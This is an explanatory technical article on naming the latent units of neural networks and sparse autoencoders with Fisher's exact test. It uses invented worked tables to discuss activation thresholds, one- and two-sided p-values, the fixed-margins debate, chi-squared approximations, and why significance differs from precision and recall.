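# Naming learned latent units with Fisher's exact test: validity, multiple comparisons and spurious associations

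## How a learned unit gets a concept's name

Fisher's exact test measures whether two yes-or-no properties occur together more or less often than chance would explain. Researchers who study neural networks use it to name a network's internal variables. If one variable is active mainly on pictures of ducks, and so much overlap would rarely arise by chance, they call it a duck unit. The procedure works equally well in biology, where the names are cell types and gene pathways. It needs only activations and labels, and a computer can repeat it for every variable. It is harder to establish whether the names are right, and the answer depends largely on decisions made before the test.

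### Units, concepts and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Schwalbe's (2022) review, *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls the space of these outputs the layer's latent space. Each coordinate of this space is a latent unit, or unit for short, and its value on a given input is its activation. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a unit has an activation at every position in the image, so one image produces a map of activations.

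A concept is a property that people have a name for. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Fisher's test requires the two-valued case, in which every item is labelled as either having the concept or not, such as duck or no duck, or T cell or some other cell.

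Many networks never see such labels. An autoencoder, for instance, consists of an encoder that compresses the input into a few latent numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them, and training does no more than reduce the rebuilding error. Nothing in that objective ties the seventh coordinate to a word. In large networks a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes matters worse, and researchers train sparse autoencoders to pull such mixtures apart. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of activations from an existing network and computes

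z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b)),  x̂ = Vᵀz + b,

where W, V and b are learned, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and z usually has several times as many entries as x. The function σ sets negative or small entries to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while holding down the number of non-zero entries in z, either through a penalty or, in the "TopK" version, by keeping only the K largest entries for each input. The entries of z are the units that most current work sets out to name.

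Sparsity does not guarantee that a unit is meaningful. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list known ways it fails: one concept may be split across several units, a general unit may not respond to cases that more specialised units cover, and concepts that often occur together may merge into one unit. Researchers therefore have to find out after training what each unit responds to, and there are too many units to inspect by eye. For example, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, obtained 82,525 working units from a single model of gene activity in cells.

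### From activations to a name

The analyst first runs a set of labelled items through the network and records every unit's activation on every item. Activations are continuous, but the test uses binary values, so the analyst must decide when a unit counts as active.

For a sparse autoencoder, the obvious rule is to count a unit as active whenever its activation is above zero, since most activations are exactly zero. Klotz and colleagues use this rule, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known underlying features. The rule counts a weak activation as much as a strong one. Klotz and colleagues accept this deliberately, because they think a unit that encodes different concepts at different strengths has not separated them and should score badly.

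The units of an ordinary autoencoder are rarely exactly zero and may be negative, so the analyst needs a quantile as a cutoff. In *Infusing structural assumptions into dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Hackenberg, Brunn and colleagues (2025) selected the cells in the top tenth of each latent dimension and, separately, those in the bottom tenth. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a much stricter threshold for each unit, set so that its activation exceeded it at only 0.5% of image positions.

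"Top k" has two meanings in this literature. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) picks out the K sentences that activate each unit most. A TopK sparse autoencoder instead picks out the K most active units for each input, so a given unit may be active on many inputs or on none. Ranking the items for each unit, like using a quantile, fixes in advance how many items count as active, which can limit how well the unit matches a concept. If only 0.5% of items can count as active, the unit can cover at most a tenth of a concept present on 5% of them, even if its activation follows the concept perfectly.

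Sorting items by whether the unit is active and whether the concept is present gives a 2×2 table of four counts, whose row and column totals are called its margins. The null hypothesis is that unit and concept are independent, meaning the concept is as common among items on which the unit is active as among the rest. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For naming, this usually means at least as much overlap between unit and concept, which makes the test one-sided. The analyst fixes a significance level beforehand, commonly 0.05, and if the p-value falls below it, rejects independence and calls the association significant. Fisher's test computes the p-value by exact counting with the margins held fixed, while other tests rely on approximations that become less accurate when counts are small.

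An analyst who tests thousands of units against hundreds of concepts at the 0.05 level will reject many true null hypotheses, and therefore corrects for multiple comparisons. A common choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. Some analysts then name the unit after every concept that remains significant after the correction, while others use only the concept with the smallest p-value or the highest score. Assigning a name on the evidence of an association is called an alignment.

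### Two designs behind the same table

An analyst can build a 2×2 table for a unit in two ways. In the first, which we can call the sample design, the analyst counts the network's inputs or parts of them, such as images, words, cells or positions in a protein. Suppose the analyst runs 1,000 images through a network and 50 of them show a duck.

| | Duck | No duck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 30 | 20 | 50 |
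| Unit inactive | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Under independence, the expected count in the upper left cell is 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 images, but the observed count is 30. Published studies apply this design to many kinds of items. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* uses structural variants, which are large differences between one genome and a reference. Each reported variant is labeled as real or a false alarm, and an odds ratio for each sparse-autoencoder unit shows which of the two labels the unit is associated with. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* uses amino acid positions in proteins, and compares unit activations inside annotated RNA-binding regions with activations outside them.

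In the enrichment design, the analyst counts members of a catalogue, typically genes, rather than inputs. The analyst ranks the genes by how strongly each activates the unit, then checks how many of the top genes belong to a set that biologists have already described. Biologists have long used the same method, called gene-set enrichment, on lists of genes from laboratory experiments. In another invented example, there are 10,000 genes, 100 of them in a pathway, and the unit's top 20 genes include 6 from that pathway.

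| | In pathway | Not in pathway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among unit's top 20 genes | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| All other genes | 94 | 9,886 | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Under independence, the expected count in the upper left cell would be 0.2 genes. Kendiukhov used this design with the 20 genes that had the highest mean activation, comparing each unit with five databases of pathways and molecular interactions, and also tested units against cell types.

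Both tables use the same test, but on different kinds of evidence. Adding images enlarges the duck table, so a real association will yield a smaller p-value. Adding cells makes the gene ranking steadier but doesn't enlarge the gene table, because the analyst averages over cells before ranking. The gene ranked twentieth counts fully and the gene ranked twenty-first doesn't count at all, however close their activations. The figure 9,886 also depends on which genes the analyst includes as candidates (the background set), and the activations don't determine that choice. The names also mean different things, since a duck unit is active when a duck is present, whereas a pathway unit responds most to certain genes, several of which share a pathway.

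### Other ways to score a match

Several measures other than Fisher's test can show how well a unit and a concept coincide. Intersection over union is the number of items with both the concept and an active unit, divided by the number with at least one of them, and the analyst accepts pairs above some threshold. F1 combines precision (the share of items activating the unit that have the concept) with recall (the share of items with the concept that activate the unit), and it ranks pairs in the same order as intersection over union. The area under the ROC curve needs no activity cut-off. It is the probability that the unit is more active on a random item with the concept than on a random item without it, with ties counting half. Mutual information measures how much knowing the unit's state reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

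None of these scores is a p-value, though some are used with a significance test. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) checks neuron labels with the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of activations on images of the target concept with those on other images. Its statistic is the area under the ROC curve multiplied by a constant. The main practical difference is that a p-value shrinks as items are added, while the scores converge to a fixed value.

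### Network Dissection and the BERT clusters

Systematic naming of units largely began with Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues assembled images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image, kept the region where activation was in the unit's top 0.5%, and computed that region's intersection over union with each concept across the whole collection. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, it was named after the highest-scoring one.

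*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and notes that it came without further explanation. Because of the 0.5% rule, how strict the threshold is depends partly on the concept's size, and it is stricter for sky than for a doorknob. If a concept covers a tenth of the image area, a unit that highlights half a percent of the image can score at most 0.05, and to pass 0.04 it must place about four fifths of its highlighted area on the concept. If the concept covers only half a percent of the image, about one thirteenth is enough. Bau and colleagues report that their comparisons between networks do not depend on the threshold, since other values changed the number of detectors but left the order of the networks stable.

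Bau and colleagues had better evidence for the names than the threshold. Human raters looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and judged whether a given phrase described them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer of one network, against 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also mixed the 256 units of a layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If all directions in the latent space matched concepts equally well, this number should not have fallen, so there is some reason to name individual units.

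Na and colleagues soon extended unit naming to text. Without using labels, they drew candidate names from the sentences that most activated a unit, breaking them into phrases, words and parts of words. They then made an artificial sentence for each candidate by repeating it, and kept the three candidates whose sentences activated the unit most. They named one unit in a translation network "legal, law, legislative".

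Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, also used existing labels, but applied them to groups of words. They sorted the representations of about 210,000 word occurrences in BERT, a language model, into 1,000 clusters, with each occurrence in exactly one cluster. A cluster matched a linguistic category if at least 90% of its words carried that tag. Part-of-speech tags matched 30% of clusters and letter casing 23%, while most other categories matched fewer than 10%. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share rose to 50%, which they took as a sign that BERT had learned the coarser classes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because merging tags can easily create matches under the 90% rule but can never remove them. The rule also ignores how common a tag is, so a tag carried by 90% of all words would match many clusters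 formed at random.

### Present practice

Much recent work still names learned units without a comparison with chance. Hackenberg and colleagues trained a "boosting autoencoder", whose encoder links each latent dimension to a small set of genes, on nerve cells from the visual cortex of mice. They used ten dimensions and withheld the known cell types from training. They named each dimension after the most common cell type among the cells above its 0.9 quantile, and named its negative end the same way from the cells below the 0.1 quantile. This method always produces a name, and a dimension of pure noise would tend to get the name of the most common cell type in the data. Fisher's test would instead compare a cell type's share in the tail with its share among the remaining cells. Hackenberg and colleagues also had other evidence for their names, because the genes linked most strongly to each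 dimension included known markers of the matching cell type.

In work on sparse autoencoders for images, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) links a unit to attributes that recur among the images that activate it most strongly, and in this way finds a unit for gull-like birds. Klotz and colleagues instead start from the concept and look for the unit with the highest F1, or for a small group of units that together cover the concept. Some unit will always have the highest score, and that score rises with the number of units, so they subtract the score of an autoencoder with random weights.

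Language models now assign some of the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model judges whether a text contains each unit's described concept and is instructed to answer yes if the text is merely "related to" the concept. This broad criterion puts more texts in the "present" column of the table before the test is run.

Significance testing is more common in biology, presumably because gene-set enrichment was already routine there, but the tests do not always assess the name. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses tests to select units layer by layer and, in a separate step, pairs units with their best-matching motif (a short recurring sequence pattern). Kendiukhov's atlas does test the names, using a one-sided Fisher's test for each pairing of a unit's top genes with a known gene set and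 a Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off of 0.05.

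## Fisher's exact test on one unit and one concept

In an invented data set of 20 images, eight show a duck. A unit is active on six images, five of which show a duck.

| | Duck | No duck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Unit inactive | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Ducks appear in 40% of the images, so if unit and concept were independent, the expected overlap would be 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 images. The odds of a duck are 5 to 1 when the unit is active and 3 to 11 when it is inactive, so the sample odds ratio is (5 × 11)/(1 × 3) = 18.3. This association is strong, but with only 20 images, some of it could be due to chance.

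### Counting the possible overlaps

With the margins fixed, the overlap determines the whole table. If the overlap is a, the other three cells must be 6 − a, 8 − a and 6 + a. The analyst therefore needs only the probability of each possible overlap, from 0 to 6.

If the null hypothesis is true, any six of the 20 images are as likely as any other six to be the ones that activate the unit. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(20, 6) = 38,760 sets of six images. A set with overlap a contains a of the 8 duck images and 6 − a of the 12 others, so

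P(overlap = a) = C(8, a) × C(12, 6 − a) / C(20, 6).

For N items, of which K have the concept and n activate the unit, the formula is C(K, a) × C(N − K, n − a) / C(N, n). This is the hypergeometric distribution. For the 20 images it gives these values:

| Overlap | Sets of six images | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 924 | 0.0238 |
| 1 | 6,336 | 0.1635 |
| 2 | 13,860 | 0.3576 |
| 3 | 12,320 | 0.3179 |
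| 4 | 4,620 | 0.1192 |
| 5 | 672 | 0.0173 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.0007 |

The formula does not include the frequency of ducks in the wider world. Its inventor, the statistician Ronald Fisher, valued the method for not needing such a rate. *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (Fisher, 1935) uses a table of criminals' twin brothers, in which 10 of 13 identical twins had convictions themselves, against 2 of 17 non-identical twins. Fisher wanted to know how often so large a difference would arise if the causes of conviction were the same in both groups. Nobody knew how likely a criminal's twin was to be convicted, so he proposed to "blot out the contents of the table" and keep only the margins. If the margins alone contain no information about the association, he argued, only the relative probabilities of the 13 ways to fill in the table matter, and these are the same whatever the conviction rate. For his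 twins, the probability of a difference at least as large in the same direction is about 0.0005.

### One-sided and two-sided p-values

An overlap at least as large as the observed one means 5 or 6, so the one-sided p-value is (672 + 28)/38,760 = 0.018. The one-sided test suits naming because a unit that becomes inactive when a duck appears should not be named "duck".

An analyst who would also accept the name "no duck" needs a two-sided test, which counts unusually small overlaps as well. *Testing Spatial Symmetry Using Contingency Tables Based on Nearest Neighbor Relations* gives two ways to calculate the two-sided p-value. The usual way is to add the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed table. The other is to double the one-sided p-value. In the duck example, the only small overlap that could be added is 0. Its probability is 0.0238, higher than the 0.0173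 for the observed overlap of 5, so the usual method leaves it out and the two-sided p-value is again 0.018. Doubling gives 0.036.

The one-sided and two-sided p-values are equal here, but a small change in the data can make them differ. If we remove one of the 11 images that have no duck and do not activate the unit, an overlap of 0 becomes less probable than an overlap of 5 (462 sets against 616), so the usual rule includes it in the two-sided p-value. The one-sided p-value rises from 0.018 to only 0.024, but the two-sided one rises to 0.041.

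Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, found similar jumps under a related rule, which counts every overlap at least as far from the expected value as the observed one. In one of his examples, dropping one observation out of 80 cut the p-value from 0.036 to 0.016. He recommended doubling the one-sided p-value instead, under which the same change moved the result only from 0.023 to 0.021. He also printed a 1946 letter in which Fisher defended doubling because it amounts to halving the significance level, which is sensible for someone who would act on a difference in either direction. An analyst who decides before looking at the data to name a unit only if the overlap is large doesn't need to choose between these rules.

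### Why the test rejects too rarely

An overlap of 5 is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.018), but an overlap of 4 is not (p = 0.137). Because no possible overlap gives a p-value between these two, a test at the nominal 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only 1.8% of the time. The test is therefore conservative, meaning that it produces fewer false rejections than the 5% level allows, but it also misses more real associations.

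The analyst could get a false positive rate of exactly 5% by always rejecting when the overlap is 5 or 6 and randomly rejecting 27% of the time when it is 4. Few people would want to name units this way, since two people with the same table could reach opposite conclusions.

A more practical adjustment is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed overlap. Here it is (28 + 336)/38,760 = 0.0094. When the null hypothesis is true, the mid-p value averages exactly one half over all possible tables, as the p-value of a continuous measurement would, whereas the ordinary p-value of Fisher's test averages more than one half. But the mid-p value doesn't guarantee that the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen level. At the 1% level, 0.0094 is significant, although chance alone produces an overlap of 5 or more 1.8% of the time. At the 5% level, the adjustment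 changes nothing in this example, because an overlap of 4 has a mid-p value of 0.078 and is still not significant.

The margins also limit how small the p-value can be. It is smallest when all six active images show a duck, which gives 28/38,760 = 0.0007. The analyst can calculate this minimum before looking at the overlap. If the analyst requires a p-value below 0.0005, as someone who corrects for many tests might, no result on these 20 images can justify naming the unit "duck". A unit active on only two of the images could not be significant even at the 5% level, since its smallest possible p-value is C(8, 2)/C(20, 2) = 0.147.

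Yates met the same problem in a quality-control procedure for testing batches of anti-tank shot against a standard. When nearly all the shots penetrated the test plate, or nearly none did, the result was never significant, however bad the batch. He proposed recording "No verdict" in such cases. The same label would suit a unit whose smallest attainable p-value is above the threshold. Recording the unit as unrelated to ducks would be misleading, because no association could have been significant in a data set of that size.

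### The dispute over the margins

Fisher's test holds both margins fixed, even if the analyst fixed only one or neither in advance. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1940s. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, trace the controversy to the different ways a table can arise and the different ways to eliminate unknown quantities such as Fisher's conviction rate. They write that one table can therefore have several different p-values.

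In 1945 George Barnard proposed a test that he claimed was more powerful than Fisher's. Yates explains the disagreement with a table of six items, which here are images. A unit is active on three images that all show a duck and inactive on three that do not. Fisher's test fixes both margins, so there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to choose the active images, and the p-value is 1/20. Barnard fixed only the numbers of active and inactive images. If each image shows a duck with probability π, the probability of this table is π³(1 − π)³, which has a maximum of 1/64 at π = 1/2. At that value of π, the probability that exactly three of the six images show a duck is 20/64, and multiplying this by Fisher's 1/20 gives 1/64. The two sides disagree about whether the factor 20/64, the probability of getting three duck images, belongs in the p-value.

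Yates used a bet to argue for treating both margins as fixed. Suppose we draw two samples of five items, where each item has some property with probability one half. The share with the property is at least 0.6 higher in the first sample with probability 0.055. Once we know how many of the ten items have the property, this probability becomes 0.103 if five have it, 0.083 if three or seven do, 0.024 if four or six do, and zero otherwise. A gambler who relies on 0.055 will lose money to an opponent who knows the total. Yates concluded that the analyst should use the margins, because they show how sensitive a table is to an association but give almost no evidence of whether there is one. Fifty years earlier, he had given a simpler argument from symmetry. Nothing distinguishes rows from columns, so if we may fix the row totals, we may equally fix the column totals, and the two tests can agree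 only if both are fixed.

Barnard withdrew his test in 1949. In the discussion of Yates's 1984 paper, he compared independence with an odds ratio of about 7.4 for the six-item table and found that the cells contained almost 14 times as much information as the margins.

Other statisticians were not persuaded, mainly because the test is so conservative. In 1978 Joseph Berkson calculated how often Fisher's one-sided test at a nominal 5% rejects a true null hypothesis when only the sample sizes are fixed. With a true proportion of one half, his figures, which Yates reproduces, are 1.1% for two samples of 5, 2.1% for two samples of 20, and 3.8% for two samples of 100. Berkson also imagined a trial in which 30 of 35 patients recover on a new treatment and 24 of 35 on the old one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.077, while the uncorrected chi-squared test, which Berkson preferred, gives 0.044.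 Yates replied that Berkson's rates average over margins that the experimenter did not observe. He added that a p-value of 1 in 13 is evidence worth having, and he blamed much of the quarrel on treating 5% as a dividing line. This is a good answer for someone who reports p-values, but it helps less with an automatic naming procedure, which has to accept or reject each name at some threshold.

In 1970 R. D. Boschloo found a way to keep Fisher's ordering of the tables while recovering some of the lost power. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) describes the idea as using the p-value from the conditional test, which fixes both margins, as the test statistic in an unconditional test, which does not. The analyst calculates the probability that Fisher's p-value would be at least as small as the observed one if only the row totals were fixed, and takes the maximum over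 all possible frequencies of the concept. For the 20-image table, with 6 active and 14 inactive images, Fisher's p-value is 0.018 and this maximum is 0.0083, reached when the concept is present in about 30% of images. Boschloo's test rejects whenever Fisher's does and in some other cases, while still keeping the false rejection rate at or below the nominal level.

Many later recommendations favour this side. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009) warn that Fisher's test is conservative and that the chi-squared test may reject a true null hypothesis more often than its nominal level allows. They prefer unconditional tests or Fisher's test with the mid-p adjustment, which is easy to compute and gives similar results. In a trial they use as an example, 7 of 34 children on a standard dose survived for 24 hours, against 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054, and doubling the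 one-sided mid-p value gives 0.030, so only the mid-p result is significant at 5%. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* reports that conditioning can lose up to 26% of the information. This is hard to reconcile with Barnard's figure, although the loss does vary from table to table.

Fay and Hunsberger (2021), in *Practical valid inferences for the two-sample binomial problem*, conclude that no single method has every desirable property. Statisticians are still developing new unconditional tests, as in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025).

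### Fixed margins and the naming of units

The case for fixing both margins is stronger for naming units than it is in general, because the analyst usually has one labelled data set and the labels do not depend on the network. The analyst could keep the activations fixed and shuffle the eight duck labels over the 20 images. Of the C(20, 8) = 125,970 ways to place the labels, 2,275 give an overlap of 5 or more. The ratio is 0.018, the same p-value as before. Fisher's test is therefore a permutation test, which compares the observed result with the results of all possible shuffles. Shuffling changes neither the number of ducks nor the number of active images, so every shuffle has the observed margins.

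Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reach a similar view from experiments. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, the same number of people would have recovered whoever received it, so a test of that hypothesis has to fix the number of recoveries. They show that a permutation test of independence uses the same calculation, with the outcomes fixed by construction. Whether an image shows a duck is also a fixed outcome, because it stays the same whichever images activate the unit.

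Ranking the items or using a quantile cutoff fixes the other margin too. In the enrichment design, both margins are clearly fixed because the analyst takes the top 20 genes and a published pathway has a known number of members. An unconditional test would include pathways of other sizes, which are irrelevant to the question. Fisher's test is therefore well suited to Kendiukhov's gene-set tables.

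Barnard's argument is stronger when the unit counts as active whenever its activation is above zero and the images are a random sample from a larger collection. Another sample would then have had different margins, so an analyst who wants to generalise to the collection can reasonably let them vary. Boschloo's test would find some associations that Fisher's misses. But it requires a search over all possible frequencies of the concept for each table, while Fisher's p-value is a short sum, and a study of tens of thousands of units has many tables. The mid-p value takes as little computation as Fisher's and recovers much of the power, so it is a reasonable choice if the analyst can accept an error rate sometimes a little above the nominal one.

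### When a chi-squared test gives the same answer

Before computers, the usual test was Pearson's chi-squared, which measures how far the table is from independence and compares the result with the continuous chi-squared distribution. If the cells are a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the statistic is N(ad − bc)² divided by the product of the four marginal totals. In 1934 Yates improved the approximation by subtracting N/2 from the absolute value of ad − bc before squaring, to account for counts being whole numbers. For the 20-image table, the uncorrected statistic is 6.71, with a one-sided p-value of 0.005, far below the exact 0.018. The corrected statistic is 4.38, with a one-sided p-value of 0.018.

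Relying on that agreement would have broken Fisher's own rule of thumb, which requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. Two of the expected counts here are 2.4 and 3.6. The approximation works in this case because the distribution of overlaps is fairly symmetric. With a rarer concept and a less active unit, the distribution is lopsided and the approximation gets worse, even in a large data set. If the overlap in the earlier example of 1,000 images, with 50 ducks and a unit active on 50 images, were 7 instead of 30, Fisher's one-sided p-value would be 0.0097. The chi-squared test would give 0.0039 with the correction and 0.0014 without it, so both versions make the evidence look stronger than it is.

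Yates pointed out that the disagreement between the exact and chi-squared tests depends mainly on the smallest expected count, and much less on the total. That count is 2.5 in the 1,000-image table, about the same as with 20 images. If a concept is present on 1% of items and a unit is active on 1%, an expected overlap of 5 requires 50,000 items. Sparse units and rare concepts are common in this work, so a large data set alone is not a reason to switch to chi-squared. When every expected count is large, the two tests agree closely, except perhaps at very small p-values, and the exact calculation is usually fast enough that the approximation offers little benefit.

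### What "exact" does not promise

The word "exact" refers to the counting, which keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below the nominal level, provided that every shuffle of the labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Zhang and Zhao distinguish a randomization test, in which an experimenter assigned the treatments at random, from what they call a quasi-randomization test, in which the same calculation relies on a theoretical model. Naming a unit uses a quasi-randomization test, since nobody decides at random which images will activate the unit. The assumption of equally likely shuffles can fail if, for example, many of the images are near-copies of one another.

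An exact p-value also does not describe the association. Yates gives two inoculation trials with ten subjects each that share a p-value of 0.024 but call for different conclusions, and his tables carry over directly to units. Suppose one unit is active on five of ten images, all showing ducks, and inactive on a sixth duck image. Another unit is active on five of ten images, which include all four duck images in its set and one image without a duck. The p-value is 6/252 = 0.024 for both, but the first unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/6, while the second has a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 1.

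## What a name claims beyond dependence

Calling a unit a duck unit implies more than statistical dependence between the unit and ducks. The name implies that the unit is active on most images of ducks (high recall) and on few other images (high precision). It also implies exclusiveness, meaning that the unit follows no other concept as closely and no other unit follows ducks as closely. Many readers will also assume that the network uses the unit to recognise ducks. A small p-value from Fisher's test supports only the claim of dependence, which is by far the weakest of these.

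*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must take away or alter what the network can do with the concept. By that standard, the results of Network Dissection look modest. Even its best published examples reach an intersection over union of only about 0.3, and up to 37 units in one network match "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Testing whether the network uses a unit requires changing the unit and observing the output, because a table of activations and labels cannot show it. Precision, recall and exclusiveness are easier to check because they need only labelled data.

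Let a be the number of items on which the unit is active and the concept present, b the number with the unit active only, c the number with the concept present only, and d the number with neither. Then

precision = a/(a + b),  recall = a/(a + c),

F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c),  IoU = a/(a + b + c),

where IoU is intersection over union. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.3 corresponds to an F1 of 0.46, and Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 to an F1 of 0.08. None of the four scores depends on d. The p-value and the odds ratio do, and in a large data set with a rare concept, d is nearly the whole table.

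### A significant association in a million tokens

Suppose an analyst runs 1,000,000 tokens (words or parts of words) through a language model. A unit is active on 10,000 of them, and a concept is present on 10,000.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |
| Unit inactive | 9,860 | 980,140 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

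Under independence, the expected overlap is 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 9.9. The observed overlap of 140 is about four standard deviations higher (z = 4.0), and Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.00008. This is strong evidence that the unit and the concept are associated in these data.

However, the concept is almost useless as a name for the unit. The odds ratio is 1.41, precision and recall are both 1.4%, F1 is 0.014 and IoU is 0.007. The concept is present on 1% of all tokens and on 1.4% of those that activate the unit, so predicting the concept whenever the unit activates would be wrong 98.6% of the time.

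The p-value is small because the data set is large. With the same proportions in 100,000 tokens, the overlap would be 14 against an expected 10, and the p-value would be about 0.13. With ten million tokens, z would be 12.8. Precision would be 1.4% at all three sizes.

### Intervals and minimum effects

An interval for the odds ratio shows both how strong the association is and how well the data measure it. Fisher's calculation assumes an odds ratio of 1. To test some other value ψ, the analyst multiplies the number of ways to get each overlap a by ψᵃ and divides by the new total:

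P(overlap = a) = C(K, a) C(N − K, n − a) ψᵃ / Σⱼ C(K, j) C(N − K, n − j) ψʲ.

The 95% interval contains every ψ for which the observed overlap falls outside the top and bottom 2.5% of this distribution. For the million tokens, it runs from about 1.2 to 1.7. For the earlier table of 20 images, in which five of the six images that activated the unit showed a duck, it runs from 1.1 to about 940. Both intervals exclude 1, so both associations are significant, but the token interval contains only weak associations, while the duck interval contains everything from very weak to very strong ones.

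The analyst can also change the null hypothesis from "the odds ratio is 1" to, for example, "the odds ratio is at most 2", and calculate the p-value at ψ = 2. For the million tokens, an odds ratio of 2 would give an expected overlap of 196, so an overlap of 140 is no evidence that the odds ratio exceeds 2. For the 20 images, the p-value rises from 0.018 to 0.088, so there are enough images to reject independence but too few to show that the odds ratio exceeds 2. The 1,000-image table, with 30 ducks among the 50 images that activated the unit, has an odds ratio of 70. The lower end of its interval is above 30, so the analyst can easily reject the new null hypothesis.

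A minimum odds ratio doesn't guarantee a usable name. If a concept is present on one token in 10,000, a unit with an odds ratio of 100 has a precision of only about 1%. Setting minimums for precision and recall directly is better. The duck unit in the 1,000-image table is clearly associated with ducks and has a precision of 60%. But with only 50 activations, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 74%, and a test against a precision of 50% gives a p-value of 0.10, so the data do not establish that the unit's true precision is above 50%.

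Published work sometimes applies a cut-off to the estimated odds ratio without allowing for its uncertainty. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* considers 3,700 sparse-autoencoder units that were active on at least six variants in the test data. It classes 812 as strongly biased towards real variants because their odds ratios are above 2, and 377 as strongly biased towards false alarms because theirs are below 0.5. About 88% of the variants in the study are real. If a unit unrelated to the labels were active on exactly six variants, there would be a 47% chance that all six were real, which makes the odds ratio infinite, and a 15% chance that two or more were false alarms, which puts it below 0.5. Such a unit would therefore pass one of the cut-offs about 62% of the time. The problem disappears for units with hundreds of activations, and a confidence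 interval for each unit's odds ratio would show which units are affected.

The same study describes some units by their very high precision. For example, 98.4% of the variants that activate one unit lie on the X chromosome. A unit can reach such a figure while failing to activate on most of the variants on that chromosome.

### Moving the activation threshold

All these quantities depend on the threshold above which a unit counts as active. In another invented example, a concept is present on 200 of 10,000 tokens, and the analyst tries three thresholds for the same unit.

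| Active if activation exceeds | Active tokens | With concept | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 90% | 0.30 | 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 10⁻¹²⁴ |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 9.5% | 0.17 | 10⁻³¹ |

Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall, as it usually does when stronger activations are more reliable. The p-value is smallest at the lowest threshold, where the name is wrong for 82% of activations, so choosing the threshold by p-value would give the worst precision. An analyst who looks only at the 20 strongest activations will find that the name fits almost all of them, but will miss that a threshold this high excludes nine tenths of the concept's occurrences.

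In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two text-embedding models. For each concept, they choose the unit and threshold with the highest F1 on one part of the labelled data, then report the F1 on the other part.

### Assigning names to many units

With many units and many concepts, the analyst has a table of scores and needs a rule for turning it into names. Three invented units have these F1 scores:

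| | Duck | Pond | Reeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Unit 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Unit 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If each unit gets its best concept, all three become duck units, and nothing represents ponds. If each concept gets its best unit, unit 1 represents both ducks and ponds, unit 3 represents reeds, and unit 2 has no name, although it tracks ducks nearly as well as unit 1. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total score, 1.80, makes unit 1 the pond unit, unit 2 the duck unit and unit 3 the reeds unit. Unit 1 doesn't get the name that fits it best because no other name fits unit 2 well.

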